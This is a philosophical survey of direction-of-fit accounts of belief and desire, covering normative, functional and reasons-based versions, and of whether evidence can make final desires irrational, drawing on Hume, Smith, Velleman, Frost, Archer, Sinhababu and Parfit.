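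Smith dealt with some awkward desires by looking at how people would bet. Someone who wants something will be willing to buy a ticket in a lottery that offers it as a prize. This test might reveal a desire that Sue's behaviour hides during a losing season, and would distinguish it from a belief about the result. Sobel and Copp reply that many things people want can't be prizes. Sue wants the 49ers to win a competitive match, and no lottery could give her that, since a victory awarded to the team would not be the one she wanted. Other desires are for things the person believes nobody can award.

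The Müller-Lyer case seems to me the most damaging to Smith's account, because nothing in it is irrational or confused, and Law's belief about the lines is exactly what a good belief should be. Sue's case is less damaging, because she could be an unusual person whose desires are easily disturbed, and Smith said that his account was rough.

### Hope

Functional accounts also have difficulty with states that are neither plainly beliefs nor plainly desires. Smith treated hope as a pro-attitude with the same direction of fit as desire, but Fileva (2021) argues in *A State of Besire* that it has both directions. Suppose a novelist whose self-published book has sold twenty copies hopes to win the Nobel Prize in Literature. His hope is groundless, as a belief might be, whereas a mere desire for the prize would not be. When the committee announces another winner, he will probably be unable to go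 on hoping, so hope behaves like a belief by Smith's test.

Hope doesn't give way to evidence as easily as belief does. Fileva imagines Brown, whose boss tells him that he won't get a raise. Brown stops believing that he will get one, but until he sees his next pay cheque he may still hope that his boss will change her mind. Fileva therefore proposes that a state is belief-like if it tends to disappear in the face of evidence that not-p, and desire-like if it tends to persist despite such evidence. Hope can meet both conditions because it survives strong evidence but disappears when the evidence is conclusive.

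These conditions are too easy to meet. An ordinary belief also persists despite weak evidence and disappears when the evidence is strong, so it would count as both belief-like and desire-like. Fileva could require that a desire-like state survive *strong* evidence, but then Nicole's belief in God might qualify. Brown's case does show that some states of mind withstand more evidence than others, which is hard to describe with only two directions of fit.

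A follower of Smith may say that hope is just a belief and a desire together. Fileva responds with the example of Vera and Alex, who are each given a lottery ticket. Both want to win, and both believe that they might but probably won't. Alex thinks about what he would buy and looks forward to the draw, while Vera considers the chance too small and doesn't let herself hope. If their beliefs and desires are the same, hope must involve something more. The extra element might only be a habit of attention, since Alex dwells on the prize and Vera doesn't, and a Humean could allow that without accepting a new kind of motive. Fileva's example is a better objection to the view that all mental states are beliefs, desires or combinations of them than to the claim that motivation requires a desire.

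### "Beliefs should fit the world"

Many of the awkward cases involve people who do not believe or want as they should, which suggests replacing "tends to" with "ought to". Fred's belief does not disappear when he sees the clouds, but it ought to, and that may be what makes it a belief. *Direction of Fit Accounts of Belief and Desire Revisited* (2010), a reply to Sobel and Copp, recommends that Humeans adopt a normative reading because it would save the metaphor.

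The change of wording does not deal with illusions, because Law *ought* to go on believing that his lines are equal, however they look. He concludes that beliefs ought to give way only to perceptions that are accurate, or that the person has no independent reason to doubt. He accepts this norm, but thinks it amounts to the familiar advice to proportion one's beliefs to the evidence.

A normative account could relate beliefs directly to the world, without mentioning perceptions. On the simplest version, a person ought to believe that p only if p, but may properly desire that p even if not-p. This captures the original contrast between the belief that it is raining and the desire for rain.

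Sobel and Copp object that the account presupposes what it has to explain, which is why some states can be true while others can only be satisfied. If it is raining, the belief that it is raining is true and the desire for rain is satisfied. What the person believes or wants is the case in both instances, but the account treats the match as truth for the belief and as mere satisfaction for the desire. Zangwill (1998), in *Direction of fit and normative functionalism*, had already remarked that this raises the problem of how to distinguish the two.

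A defender could answer that the norm requires only that a person not believe that p when not-p. Because this doesn't mention truth, one could then define truth as the kind of match that the norm demands. That seems to meet the objection as stated, but it leaves the norm unexplained, including why it applies to belief and not to desire.

Searle's phrase "responsible for fitting" has its own difficulty with beliefs about the future. Kissine (2007) observes in *Direction of Fit* that someone who believes it will rain tomorrow takes tomorrow's weather as given and expects her belief to fit it, but she also expects the world to develop in a way that fits her belief. Kissine's remedy is to separate what a state is about from how the mind presents it. Without some such distinction, an expectation can seem to have the direction of fit of a desire.

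The other half of the slogan, that the world should change to fit our desires, is even harder to take literally. Platts qualified it with the word "crudely". Frost notes that there is no moral sense in which the world should change to fit someone's desire to commit murder out of curiosity. Law says that we want to know what a desire is for before deciding whether it ought to persist. We can say that a belief ought not to be false without knowing what it is about.

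### Zangwill's rational essences

Zangwill's own account relates beliefs and desires to other states of mind instead of to the world. He holds that each has a "rational essence", meaning that certain rational relations are part of what makes a state a belief or a desire. As Sobel and Copp report it, a state is a belief that p only if the perceptual experience that p would rationalise it (make it reasonable), and a desire that p only if it would by itself rationalise the intention to bring it about that p.

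This definition improves on the simple slogan because it doesn't rely on the difference between truth and satisfaction. It also connects desires with action, whereas the claim that a desire may properly persist leaves out what the desire is for. And it allows for people who reason badly, since an experience can make a belief reasonable even for someone who refuses to form it.

But Zangwill's definition, like Smith's, relies on an introduced state. The driver's experience of a puddle does not make it reasonable for her to believe that there is water on the road, because she knows that such appearances can be misleading. If she has to accept the experience as accurate, it involves a belief. It is also unclear what a perceptual experience that 2 + 2 = 4 would be, or why Jim's belief about arithmetic would need one.

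Sobel and Copp also object to every normative account. They think a state is subject to certain norms *because* it is a belief, so the norms can't be what makes it a belief. They draw a comparison with murder, which is wrong while other killings may not be, and say some non-moral difference must explain this. Likewise, if beliefs should track the world and desires need not, some non-normative difference must explain why, for instance that to believe something is to take it to be true.

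Zangwill would reject the comparison, and not every case is like murder. A piece of wood is a bishop in chess because of the rules about how players may move it, and nothing about the wood explains why they may move it only diagonally. If belief were like this, its norms would need no deeper explanation. But nobody made up the rules of belief, unlike those of chess, so a philosopher who says that norms constitute belief should give some account of where they come from. Zangwill later asks, in *Normativity and the Metaphysics of Mind*, what follows for metaphysics if attitudes have essential normative properties, and defends a weak form of realism about them.

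### Humberstone's second-order intentions

Humberstone had tried to say where the norms come from in an article of 1992. Frost reports that he found Anscombe's talk of mistakes congenial but thought that it left the source of the standard mysterious. He located the source in the person's own intentions about her beliefs and wants. Using B for believing, W for wanting and a slash for "given that", his definitions are:

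- for belief, Intend (not-Bp / not-p)
- for desire, Intend (p / Wp)

On Humberstone's account, someone who believes that p intends not to believe it, given that not-p, and someone who wants p intends that p come about, given that she wants it. These intentions are second-order because they concern other attitudes. He held that having them is part of what makes those attitudes beliefs or desires.

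The account explains why a useful false belief is still mistaken. A patient might recover faster because she wrongly believes that her illness is mild, but her belief still fails a standard she sets for herself whenever she believes anything. This is why Humberstone did not define belief in terms of what people desire or value. Someone might value having a false belief, but that would not make the belief correct.

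A smoker who is trying to quit is an obvious counterexample to the definition of desire, since he may badly want a cigarette without intending to get one. Humberstone acknowledged that "intend" was not quite the right word, but he did not supply a better one. Frost jokingly calls the missing attitude a "humberstention". It must be something like an intention but without the commitment, and Frost objects that we know of no such attitude.

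The account is also circular, as Humberstone acknowledged. An intention is itself a state that the world must fit, so he explains belief's direction of fit using a state with the opposite direction, and explains that opposite direction in terms of itself. Some believers may also lack the required intention. A dog can apparently believe that there is food in its bowl without intending anything about its beliefs.

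### Gregory's account in terms of reasons

Gregory (2012) argues in *Changing direction on direction of fit* that Humberstone's analysis faces a problem similar to the standard one for Smith's. This seems right, since Smith needs a perception that plays the role of a belief without being one, and Humberstone needs an attitude that plays the role of an intention without being one.

Gregory keeps the normative approach but replaces intentions with reasons. On his account, beliefs are states that we have reason to change in light of how the world is, while desires are states that give us reason to change the world. If it is dry, you have a reason to stop believing that it is raining. If you want milk and there is none, your desire gives you a reason to buy some.

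This account fits many of the earlier cases. Fred has a reason to change his mind about the rain, whether or not he does. Sue's desire gives her a reason to cheer for the 49ers while it lasts, and the account does not require it to last. Gregory can also distinguish objective reasons, which depend on the facts, from subjective reasons, which depend on how things look to the person. Even before he sees the empty fridge, the man at work has an objective reason to give up his belief about the milk, so a definition in terms of objective reasons does not require him to perceive that the fridge is empty.

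The main difficulty concerns desire. Frost discusses an account of this general kind and doubts that merely having a desire gives a person a reason. Someone who wants to kill out of curiosity has a desire, but many philosophers deny that it gives him any reason to kill. Gregory could say that it gives him a very weak reason, which others easily outweigh. That position is respectable, but it is a substantive view about reasons, and anyone who rejects it must also reject the definition of desire.

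Frost also suspects that accounts that define direction of fit in terms of reasons are circular. We can use such a definition only if we already understand the difference between a reason to believe something and a reason to do something, and in that case direction of fit does not explain the difference between theoretical and practical thought. This is a problem for anyone who hoped that direction of fit would explain the two kinds of reason, but less of a problem for someone who only wants a reliable way to tell beliefs from desires.

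### Regarding as true and aiming at truth

All these normative accounts take belief as the model for states that have to fit the world. Velleman (1992), in *The Guise of the Good*, points out that belief is only one of many such states. Suppose you assume for the sake of argument that the butler did it. You are treating this as true, not as something to bring about, so your assumption is like a belief rather than an intention. But if he didn't do it, nothing has gone wrong. Neither the assumption nor the world was responsible for matching the other, so the definition in terms of responsibility gives the assumption no direction of fit.

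Velleman therefore separates direction of fit from aim, two things that the slogan combines. Believing, assuming and fantasising all involve regarding a proposition as true, which he calls accepting it. Desiring, hoping and wishing involve regarding it as something to be made true, which he calls approving it. For him, direction of fit is this difference between accepting and approving. The aim with which a person accepts or approves a proposition distinguishes the attitudes within each group.

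Velleman explains the aim of belief by how people regulate what they accept. Someone who assumes that the butler did it will drop the assumption when it stops being useful to the argument. Someone who fantasises about being rich accepts whatever is exciting or consoling. A believer accepts something when the evidence indicates it is true, and tends to keep accepting it until the evidence indicates otherwise. Only the believer regulates acceptance with a view to getting the truth right, which is what Velleman means by saying that belief aims at truth.

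The distinction matters because only the aim explains why a false belief is a failure. A person who fantasises that she has won the lottery regards it as true that she has won, but her fantasy is not mistaken, and it gives her no grounds for conclusions about her bank balance. So a state can have the same direction of fit as belief without being answerable to evidence.

Velleman argues that desire differs from wishing and hoping because it aims at the attainable. You can wish for something that seems impossible, and you can approve of something that has already happened, but you can desire only what seems to be a possible future outcome. This helps explain another of Frost's counterexamples to Smith. If I want a car to be red now and see that it is blue, my desire tends to disappear. Velleman can say I have learned that the car cannot be red now, though I may still wish it were. What I saw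 changed my desire by showing me what was possible, without showing that I was wrong to like red cars.

Velleman's distinction is useful, but it doesn't fully define direction of fit. He explains regulation fairly clearly but says less about what it is to regard something as true, beyond contrasting a pattern taken from the world with a pattern for the world to follow. That contrast comes close to restating the metaphor of fit. Frost objects that Velleman's ways of regarding a proposition have nothing to do with fitting, and that Velleman has changed the subject.

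Frost finds a more traditional theory in Velleman's later work, where Velleman writes that what a belief represents causes the belief, while a choice causes what it represents. But a person's belief that she is a failure may help make her one, and no future event causes anyone's present belief that it will happen. If Velleman means only that various mental mechanisms keep beliefs in line with the truth, then beliefs and choices differ without being opposites.

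### Frost's argument against any single relation

Frost's main argument, which also appeared in the *Philosophical Review* in 2014, is that no account could make them opposites in the way the metaphor requires. The word "direction" suggests a single relation between mind and world that can run either way:

- for belief, ought-to-fit (mind, world)
- for desire, ought-to-fit (world, mind)

If this were right, it would explain why there are exactly two directions, since two terms can be ordered in only two ways, and why theoretical and practical thought seem to be counterparts. But "ought" has to mean the same thing in both lines, and Frost argues that no candidate meaning works.

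The "ought" in a definition of direction of fit cannot be moral, because the world morally ought not to match a murderous desire. It cannot be based on what is good for people or helps them survive, because false beliefs are sometimes good for us and are still mistaken. Reasons and rationality cannot define the distinction either, because they come in theoretical and practical varieties and so presuppose it. The remaining option is a bare standard of correctness. There is a correct way to play Beethoven's *Hammerklavier* sonata, for example, although a pianist who wants to amuse her friends may have good reason to play it wrongly. On this view, a false belief is incorrect, and so is whatever fails to match an intention or desire.

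Even this standard does not apply uniformly. Every belief is either correct or incorrect, because the world always determines whether it is true. But the man who goes looking for shark tackle in Oxford never begins to buy any, so he makes no purchase that could be incorrect, and it is odd to say that the world in general has made a mistake. Frost considers limiting the standard to cases in which someone is trying to do something. But then it is a performance that can be correct or incorrect, which is what Anscombe wrote about, and the supposed symmetry between two kinds of mental state is lost.

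Frost finds another difference in what the two kinds of state can be about. People can have beliefs about anything, including arithmetic and the distant past. Intentions seem to be about what the person herself will do. If states with the second direction of fit are limited in this way, they are not mirror images of beliefs. If they are not, such a state could have the content that 2 + 2 = 4. Direction of fit was meant to explain action, and it would be hard to see what that state had to do with action.

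Smith's functional account is also asymmetrical, because it gives belief one tendency, to disappear, and desire two, to persist and to dispose the person to act. Frost asks why there couldn't be a state that tends to disappear but, while it lasts, disposes the person to bring about what it represents. Such a state might be bizarre, but Smith's two descriptions do not rule it out. This possibility adds to doubts about his claim that besires are incoherent, because the state's belief-like and desire-like features concern the same content.

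A Humean can respond by giving up the symmetry. Fileva notes that one could combine a normative account of belief with a descriptive account of desire, although she recognises that this may seem to undermine talk of directions. Smith suggested in a footnote that it would be better to speak directly about patterns of dispositions. His argument requires beliefs and desires to differ, but they do not have to be mirror images. However, the metaphor of opposite directions made it seem obvious that there were only these two kinds of state and that no state could belong to both. Humeans who give up the metaphor have to argue for both claims.

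### Whether Humeans need the metaphor

*In a Fitter Direction* (Milliken 2008) concludes that philosophers should abandon the direction-of-fit metaphor. Milliken thinks that beliefs and desires play more complicated roles than the metaphor suggests, and that it leads people to look for a single fundamental contrast they are unlikely to find. Sobel and Copp similarly hold that a successful functional account would have to be subtler than any direction-of-fit account.

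Smith's use of the notion supports the suspicion that no single contrast will be enough. He needs a notion broad enough to cover hopes, wishes and intentions along with ordinary wants, so that anyone with a goal has a desire, but it must also exclude beliefs, so that no belief could be a motive. If having the direction of fit of a desire just means being disposed to act, the notion covers nearly everything that moves people, but opponents will say that it also covers moral beliefs. Defining it as persisting despite contrary perceptions excludes most beliefs, but also Sue's support for the 49ers and the novelist's hope on the day of the announcement.

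These difficulties don't refute the Humean theory of motivation, because a Humean can replace Smith's account with a better one, perhaps Gregory's, and make a similar argument. The replacement doesn't have to deserve the name "direction of fit", but it must identify a real difference between beliefs and desires, and the premises about goals must remain true when restated in its terms.

However, the restated premises may support less than Humeans want. *Direction of Fit Accounts of Belief and Desire Revisited* argues that Kantians can accept a normative reading too. Kantians hold that reason can move people to act without relying on a desire they already have. They can agree that beliefs should fit the evidence and desires should follow practical norms, and still think that a judgement about what one ought to do can motivate by itself. Law similarly accepts that beliefs are typically subject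 to norms about evidence and desires to moral and prudential norms, but thinks this is irrelevant to whether the Humean theory is true.

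## Whether direction of fit puts final desires beyond the reach of evidence

Even a perfect definition of direction of fit would not settle whether evidence can count against a final desire. According to the Humean thesis, no evidence can by itself make such a desire irrational. Hume defended this view two centuries before anyone wrote about directions of fit, and his argument relies on assumptions that are not part of the metaphor.

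### Hume's argument

In *A Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume calls a passion, his word for desires as well as emotions, "an original existence". He means that a passion is not a copy of anything else. An idea of a tree copies the tree, and may copy it badly. But Hume says his anger no more refers to another object than his thirst does, or his being over five feet tall. He thinks something conflicts with truth and reason only if it is a copy that disagrees with what it copies. Since passions are not copies, he concludes that they can't conflict with reason.

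Hume wrote that it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratched finger, to choose one's own ruin to spare a stranger slight uneasiness, or to prefer what one admits is the lesser good. He held that a passion is unreasonable only when a false judgement accompanies it, and even then, strictly speaking, the judgement is unreasonable, not the passion.

The comparison with height is hard to accept because anger, unlike height, is directed at someone and is usually about something. Smith (2013), in *A constitutivist theory of reasons*, restates the argument without the comparison. On his reading, wanting something for its own sake means liking it, or being disposed to bring it about, because of what it is in itself. The desire's content describes how the world would be if it were as the person would like, not how the world is, so the desire can't be true or false.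 Smith thinks Hume also assumes that a reason is always a consideration in favour of the truth of some proposition. If that assumption is right, there can't be reasons for a state that is neither true nor false.

In terms of evidence, the argument is:

1. Evidence counts for or against a state of mind only by counting for or against the truth of something that the state represents as being so.
2. A final desire does not represent anything as being so.
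3. Therefore, no evidence counts for or against a final desire.

Smith illustrates the conclusion with a man who tortures a baby for fun. If the man knows what he is doing and wants fun more than anything else, on Hume's view he may not be irrational. He might even be irrational if he *didn't* torture the baby, since this would suggest that he had misjudged the evidence or failed to take the means to his end. A Humean can still call the man cruel and try to stop him, but can't accuse him of a mistake in reasoning or of ignoring something he should have learned from the baby's screams.

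### From one kind of evidence to all kinds

Many people reach Hume's conclusion by a shorter route, which starts from direction of fit:

1. When the world does not match a desire that p, the desire is not at fault.
2. So evidence that p is false does not count against desiring p.
3. So no evidence counts against desiring p.

We can grant the step from 1 to 2. Learning that the day is dry gives someone who wants rain no reason to stop wanting it. But the step from 2 to 3 is invalid, because she could learn things other than that p is false that might bear on her desire, such as what rain would do to the harvest or why she came to want rain.

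Orders have the same direction of fit as desires, yet some facts can still count against them. If a manager says "Shut the office door!", the fact that the door is open is no objection to the order, but it is an objection that the lock is broken and shutting the door would trap someone inside. A Humean will probably say that the broken lock matters only because the manager doesn't want to trap anyone. That may be true, but it doesn't follow from the fact that an open door is no objection.

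A Humean can fill the gap with Hume's premises that a desire represents nothing as being the case and that evidence can bear on a state of mind only through the truth of what the state represents. The argument then depends on those premises, and direction of fit supports only part of the first and none of the second. It supports the claim that someone who wants rain does not thereby represent rain as falling. It doesn't show that she represents nothing as being the case, since on some theories of desire she represents rain as good.

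### What a person might learn about his end

The conclusion might still be true. To test it, we can take each kind of evidence that seems to count against desires and ask whether a Humean can explain it as correcting a belief or an instrumental desire. Hubin (1999), in *What's Special About Humeanism*, describes a man who badly wants his estranged brother's respect. Suppose he wants it for its own sake.

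He plans to win this respect by getting rich, and then discovers that his brother looks down on rich people. This is the easiest case for the Humean, because the man's desire for money was instrumental. In *Parfit's Mistaken Metaethics*, Smith explains that for Hume an instrumental desire has two parts, a final desire and a belief about how to satisfy it. The discovery counts against the belief. In that paper, Smith takes Hume to hold that a reason for the belief is thereby a reason for the instrumental desire. In his 2013 paper, Smith attributes a stricter view to Hume, on which there are reasons only for the belief and not for the desire that contains it. Hume's remark that the judgement alone is unreasonable favours the stricter reading.

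On either reading, the man would be irrational if he still wanted money as a means to respect. Humeans require instrumental coherence, which means that the strength of an instrumental desire should depend on how strongly the person wants the end and how likely he thinks the means is to achieve it. If the man comes to think that money has no chance of winning his brother's respect, he should stop wanting it as a means to that end, though his desire for respect can remain unchanged.

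Suppose that his brother dies, still despising him. He can no longer get what he wants, but it isn't obvious that he should stop wanting it. *The Rational Significance of Desire* (Archer 2013) borrows Tony Milligan's term "helpless desire" for a desire for something we can't do anything to bring about, such as changing the past or flying like a bird. If there are such desires, the man may keep his, and the news of the death shows only that acting on it is pointless. Other philosophers, including Velleman, would say that he now has a wish instead of a desire. A Humean can accept either description, since even if the evidence has ended his desire, it hasn't shown that he was wrong to care about his brother's respect.

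The Humean can also explain the case where the man finds a letter showing that his brother has respected him for years. The man can stop trying to win his brother's respect because his belief that he lacked it was false.

Evidence about what an end is really like is a harder case. Hubin imagines a man who wants his brother's respect. A skilled psychosurgeon offers, for free, to wrestle the brother to the ground, anaesthetise him and operate on his brain to make him respect the man. The man is horrified and says he doesn't want his brother's respect *that way*. He seems to have learned something about his end that counts against wanting it.

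Hubin thinks the man has learned what his end was. When he said that he wanted his brother's respect, he meant the typical situations in which his brother respects him, where he has earned it, and not every possible one. Hubin compares this to Wittgenstein's example of someone who asks a friend to teach the children a game, and protests when the friend teaches them to gamble with dice. The protest is fair even if the person who asked had never thought of dice. Similarly, the man's desire could have excluded surgery before he had thought of it. Hubin holds that a description of someone's end must include everything that affects how much he values it for its own sake. Hubin adds in a note that the man might not object if the surgeon only removed some neuroses that were stopping his brother from recognising his achievements. That reaction would help to show which feature of respect the man cares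 about.

Hubin uses the example to defend a different claim, that anyone who has a reason for an end has a reason for the means to it. But his explanation also helps the Humean thesis about final desires. If the man wanted only earned respect, the surgeon's offer corrected his belief about what he wanted, and the desire itself was never mistaken.

This explanation is plausible for the surgeon, but a Humean can apply it too easily. Suppose the man earns his brother's respect in the ordinary way, finds that it means little to him, and loses interest in it. It seems more accurate to say that his desire changed when he found out what respect was like than that he had always wanted only a kind of respect that would mean something to him. He might have had no such condition in mind, and his earlier behaviour might not suggest one. Hubin himself allows that people sometimes "try on" an outlook and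 make it their own, rather than discovering what they value. He calls this an act of self-creation.

A Humean can accept that the desire changed and say that experience caused the change without giving the man a reason for it. This reply is consistent, but it isn't an argument for the Humean view, because the loss of the desire is equally compatible with the opposing view that the man responded sensibly to something he had learned.

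Suppose the man also learns that a hypnotist planted his desire. If the hypnotist had planted a *belief*, say that the brother lives in Leeds, the man would have good reason to doubt it, because he would have come to believe it whether or not it was true. It is harder to say what is wrong with a planted desire. If there is nothing that desires ought to be sensitive to, a desire is no worse for having come from a hypnotist. The man may dislike being manipulated and try to get rid of the desire, but a Humean will explain this as a conflict between two desires. To hold that the desire's origin counts against it even apart from this conflict, we seem to need some standard that properly formed desires would tend to meet, as properly formed beliefs tend to be true.

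The obvious candidate for this standard is that people should want what is good or worth wanting. Suppose the man learns that his brother respects only ruthless people, and concludes that his brother's respect isn't worth having. A Humean could say that the man only ever wanted the respect of a decent brother, and has now learned more about what his end was, or that he wanted respect because he thought it would make him a better person, so his desire was instrumental. If neither is true, a Humean can say that the man has corrected a belief about what is worth having. He may keep the desire without being irrational, since on Hume's view one can reasonably prefer an acknowledged lesser good.

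Unlike the others, this last explanation assumes what the Humean has to prove. Both sides agree that the man's belief about the value of respect was false. They disagree about whether the evidence against that belief is also evidence against the desire. Many people would say it is, and would find it odd if someone sincerely concluded that something was not worth wanting but still wanted it just as much. The Humean needs a reason to dismiss this reaction.

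### Direction of fit and conditions of revision

In *Reconceiving Direction of Fit*, Archer argues that a mental state's direction of fit is a different property from the conditions under which a person ought to revise it. According to Archer, we confuse the two if we reason that evidence can require us to revise beliefs because they have to fit the world, but can never require us to revise desires because they don't.

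Archer finds the confusion in the passage from Platts that many philosophers quote. Like Velleman, he points out that assuming and fantasising seem to share belief's direction of fit, although nobody has to give up a fantasy because it is false. He considers whether it would help to talk about correctness instead of revision. It might help with an assumption that someone makes in order to refute it, which may be incorrect even though there is no need to revise it. It doesn't help with fantasies, which aren't incorrect merely because they are false.

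Archer proposes that direction of fit concerns the inferences in which an attitude can figure. Someone who asserts that the office door is shut, and that if it is shut then Professor Smith is away, can validly conclude that Professor Smith is away. The inference fails if we replace the first assertion with the order "Shut the office door!", because the order is consistent with the door being open. On a common view, the order and the assertion have the same content and differ only in force. Archer doubts this, but accepts it for the sake of argument, and concludes that we can't tell from the content alone which inferences are valid. He thinks the same is true of attitudes. A belief that the door is shut supports the conclusion that Professor Smith is away, but a desire that it be shut does not.

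This test groups fantasies with beliefs. Someone pretending to be Harry Potter at a fantasy convention can reason that he is Harry Potter, that if he is Harry Potter then Voldemort killed his parents, and therefore that Voldemort killed his parents. The inference is valid, though he believes neither the first premise nor the conclusion. Orders and desires can also take part in inferences, but of another kind. From "Fight for freedom or acquiesce to authoritarianism!" and "Do not acquiesce to authoritarianism!", we can infer "Fight for freedom!". These premises guarantee that anyone who carries out the first two orders also carries out the third. They don't guarantee that the conclusion is true, since orders are neither true nor false.

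If Archer is right, we can learn from an attitude's direction of fit how to reason with it, but not when to give it up, which depends on the attitude's aim. Beliefs, unlike fantasies, aim at truth, so we ought to revise them when they are false. So we can't tell from a desire's direction of fit alone what would be a reason to revise it.

Archer's examples all come from the side of belief, and a Humean might say that evidence can never correct attitudes on the side of desire. But intentions and wishes are both on that side, and they seem to call for different responses to the same evidence. If you learn that you can't swim the Atlantic, you have a reason to give up your intention to swim it, but not to give up wishing that you could. The Humean may be able to explain that reason in terms of other things you want, such as not wasting your time, but the explanation would again rely on a theory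 of reasons and not on direction of fit.

Archer's account implies that desires cannot be true or false. This supports Hume's claim that final desires don't represent anything as being so, but not his claim that evidence bears on a state of mind only through the truth of what it represents.

### Whether reasoning can produce a desire

Another way to defend the Humean view is to claim that reasoning from evidence alone never changes what anyone wants. Sinhababu (2009), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended*, claims that action requires a desire, and adds that reasoning can change a desire only if its premises already include a desire. He calls this second principle "Desire Out? Desire In!".

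Smith's thesis P1, that every motivating reason includes a desire, doesn't imply the principle that reasoning from beliefs alone can't produce new desires. Someone could reason from beliefs alone to a new desire and then act on it, as P1 requires. Sinhababu (2008), in *A Treatise of Humean Nature*, thinks a theory that allows this is Humean in name only. Hume said reason is the slave of the passions, but on this theory reason could create new desires that oppose the old ones. Smith's own theory in *The Moral Problem* conflicts with the principle, because it allows a belief about what one would want if fully rational to produce a desire one doesn't already have.

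Sinhababu defends the principle as the simplest explanation of how people deliberate. Every theory needs desires to explain what people do when they are hungry, thirsty or lustful, and reasoning seems unable to create or remove these states. If the same kind of state can explain the rest of our behaviour, there is no need to suppose that beliefs can also produce motives by themselves. To show that it can, he relies on several features of desire besides its power to motivate. Desires direct our attention to things we associate with what we want. They cause pleasure when we come to think we are more likely to get it, and displeasure when we come to think we are less likely to. Vivid images make them stronger. They also come in two forms that feel different, positive desires, which bring disappointment when frustrated, and aversions, which bring anxiety or dread.

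Sinhababu uses these features to explain the feeling of obligation, which some philosophers regard as a motive that can't come from desire. A teacher has promised to return his students' papers in the morning, and friends invite him to a party. He feels disappointed at the thought of missing the party and anxious at the thought of facing his students with nothing to return. Sinhababu thinks that both feelings come from desires, the disappointment from a positive desire to go to the party and the anxiety from an aversion to breaking a promise. He sees no reason to add that the teacher's belief about what is right causes the anxiety, as his opponents might, because they already have to accept aversions to explain why someone surrounded by bees feels anxious and moves away.

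The most detailed counterexample comes from Stephen Darwall's book *Impartial Reason*. Roberta grows up in comfort in a small town, with only a vague idea that there is suffering elsewhere. At university she sees a film about textile workers in the southern United States, who are poorly paid and often get brown lung, and whose employers have used violence to keep out unions. She is shocked and dismayed, and decides to spend a few hours a week handing out leaflets for a boycott. Darwall thinks she needn't have had any earlier desire to relieve suffering. Her vivid awareness of the workers' situation gave her a new desire.

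Sinhababu replies that Roberta's shock and dismay are evidence of an earlier desire. If she already wanted other people not to suffer, we would expect her to feel displeasure on learning, especially from a vivid film, that there was much more suffering than she had thought. Darwall objects that someone with a desire tends to think about its object and look for ways to achieve it, which Roberta had never done. But desires can lie dormant. Sinhababu strongly desires that his mother not come to harm, and on most days he doesn't think about it because he believes she is safe.

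Sinhababu then imagines Pinkerton, who watches the same film and understands the workers' situation just as well, but dislikes working-class people and has a sadistic streak. Pinkerton looks for a summer job as one of the management's thugs. Sinhababu concludes that Pinkerton and Roberta must differ in their desires, since they know the same facts and imagine them equally vividly.

The Pinkerton case is a good objection to the view that imagination alone produces motives. It is less effective against someone who thinks that Roberta recognised the workers' suffering as a reason to help and Pinkerton didn't. Sinhababu acknowledges this in a note, where he allows his opponents to replace desire in the example with whatever state they think motivates people. He therefore has to rely on simplicity. We would expect Roberta's dismay if she had the earlier desire, but also if people can be distressed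 by what they recognise as bad, and the film doesn't show which of these happened.

Even if Sinhababu is right about Roberta, his principle doesn't imply that evidence can't make a final desire irrational. The principle describes what human reasoning can do, and he thinks it doesn't hold for every possible agent. The thesis about final desires concerns which desires are open to rational criticism. A paranoid belief is irrational even if the man who holds it can't reason himself out of it. Similarly, Pinkerton's lack of concern for the workers could be a rational failing even if he can't reason his way from the film to such concern.

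To get from the principle to the thesis, a Humean would have to add that we can criticise a desire as irrational only if the person's own reasoning could have changed it. Sinhababu doesn't add this. In his dissertation, he rejects Ralph Wedgwood's proposal that the Humean theory include the claim that all motivation comes partly from desires nobody is rationally required to have. Sinhababu objects that the truth of a theory of motivation shouldn't depend on what rationality requires. If everyone turned out to be rationally required to want pleasure, it would be strange to conclude that this desire can't be the source of anyone's actions. So he leaves room for final desires that rationality requires, even though his principle limits how we could acquire them.

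### Facts that give reasons to want something

The British philosopher Derek Parfit held that there are such requirements, and that they come from facts about the things we want. In *Rationality and Reasons*, he distinguishes desire-based theories, on which all practical reasons come from our desires or aims, from value-based theories, on which they come from facts about what is good or worth achieving, and he defends a value-based theory. He says we usually do have some reason to fulfil our desires, partly because what we want is in most cases worth achieving in some way. On his view, the facts that make an aim worth achieving give us reasons both to have it and to pursue it, and we would have these reasons even without the desire. Other reasons do depend on our having a desire, for instance when fulfilling it would give us pleasure. But Parfit thinks the reason then comes from the fact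 about pleasure rather than from the desire itself.

For Parfit, what we have reason to do depends on the facts, but what it is rational for us to do depends on our beliefs. If you wrongly believe that your hotel is on fire, it may be rational for you to jump into the canal, though you have no reason to. When you know all the relevant facts, the two agree. If facts about an end give us reasons to want it or not to want it, then evidence of those facts can make it irrational to keep wanting it. The man who learns that his brother respects only ruthless people may have lost whatever reason he had to want that respect.

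Parfit's favourite example is agony, whose nature he thinks gives everyone a reason to want to avoid it. He calls a person *procedurally* rational if he fully imagines the effects of his choices, estimates probabilities correctly and avoids wishful thinking. Humeans can agree that people ought to do these things. But a procedurally rational person might still not care about being in agony next year. In a passage from *On What Matters* (2011) that Smith quotes, Parfit says that such a person would not be fully *substantively* rational, because he would be failing to respond to his reason to want to avoid the agony.

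Parfit also argues that there must be reasons for final desires. If you have a reason to want something as a means, that reason gets its force from a reason to want what the means leads to. The second reason may depend on another in the same way, but Parfit thinks that every such chain must begin with a fact that gives you a reason to want something for its own sake. A Humean can reply that the chain begins with a final desire for which there is no reason. He can even deny that there are reasons for instrumental desires, as he must on Smith's stricter reading of Hume, and say only that people should be instrumentally coherent. Parfit's argument therefore won't persuade anyone who doesn't already think that ends need reasons.

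Smith considers two ways in which a fact about an end might give someone a reason to want it. One is that the fact is a reason to want the end because it supports the proposition that the end is good. Smith calls this the Inheritance Thesis, since the desire inherits its reasons from a belief. A defender of the thesis can agree with Hume that every reason supports the truth of some proposition, but hold against him that there are reasons for desires.

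The alternative is that a reason for a desire simply counts in favour of wanting something, without supporting the truth of any claim, and that we can't explain what "counts in favour of" means in more basic terms. Parfit holds this view, and compares the concept of a reason with those of time and necessity, which he thinks we also can't explain in other terms. He can't accept the Inheritance Thesis, because he explains goodness in terms of reasons. When he calls something good, he means roughly that it has features that would give us strong reasons to respond to it positively, for instance by wanting it. If those reasons depended on support for the claim that the thing is good, his explanation would be circular.

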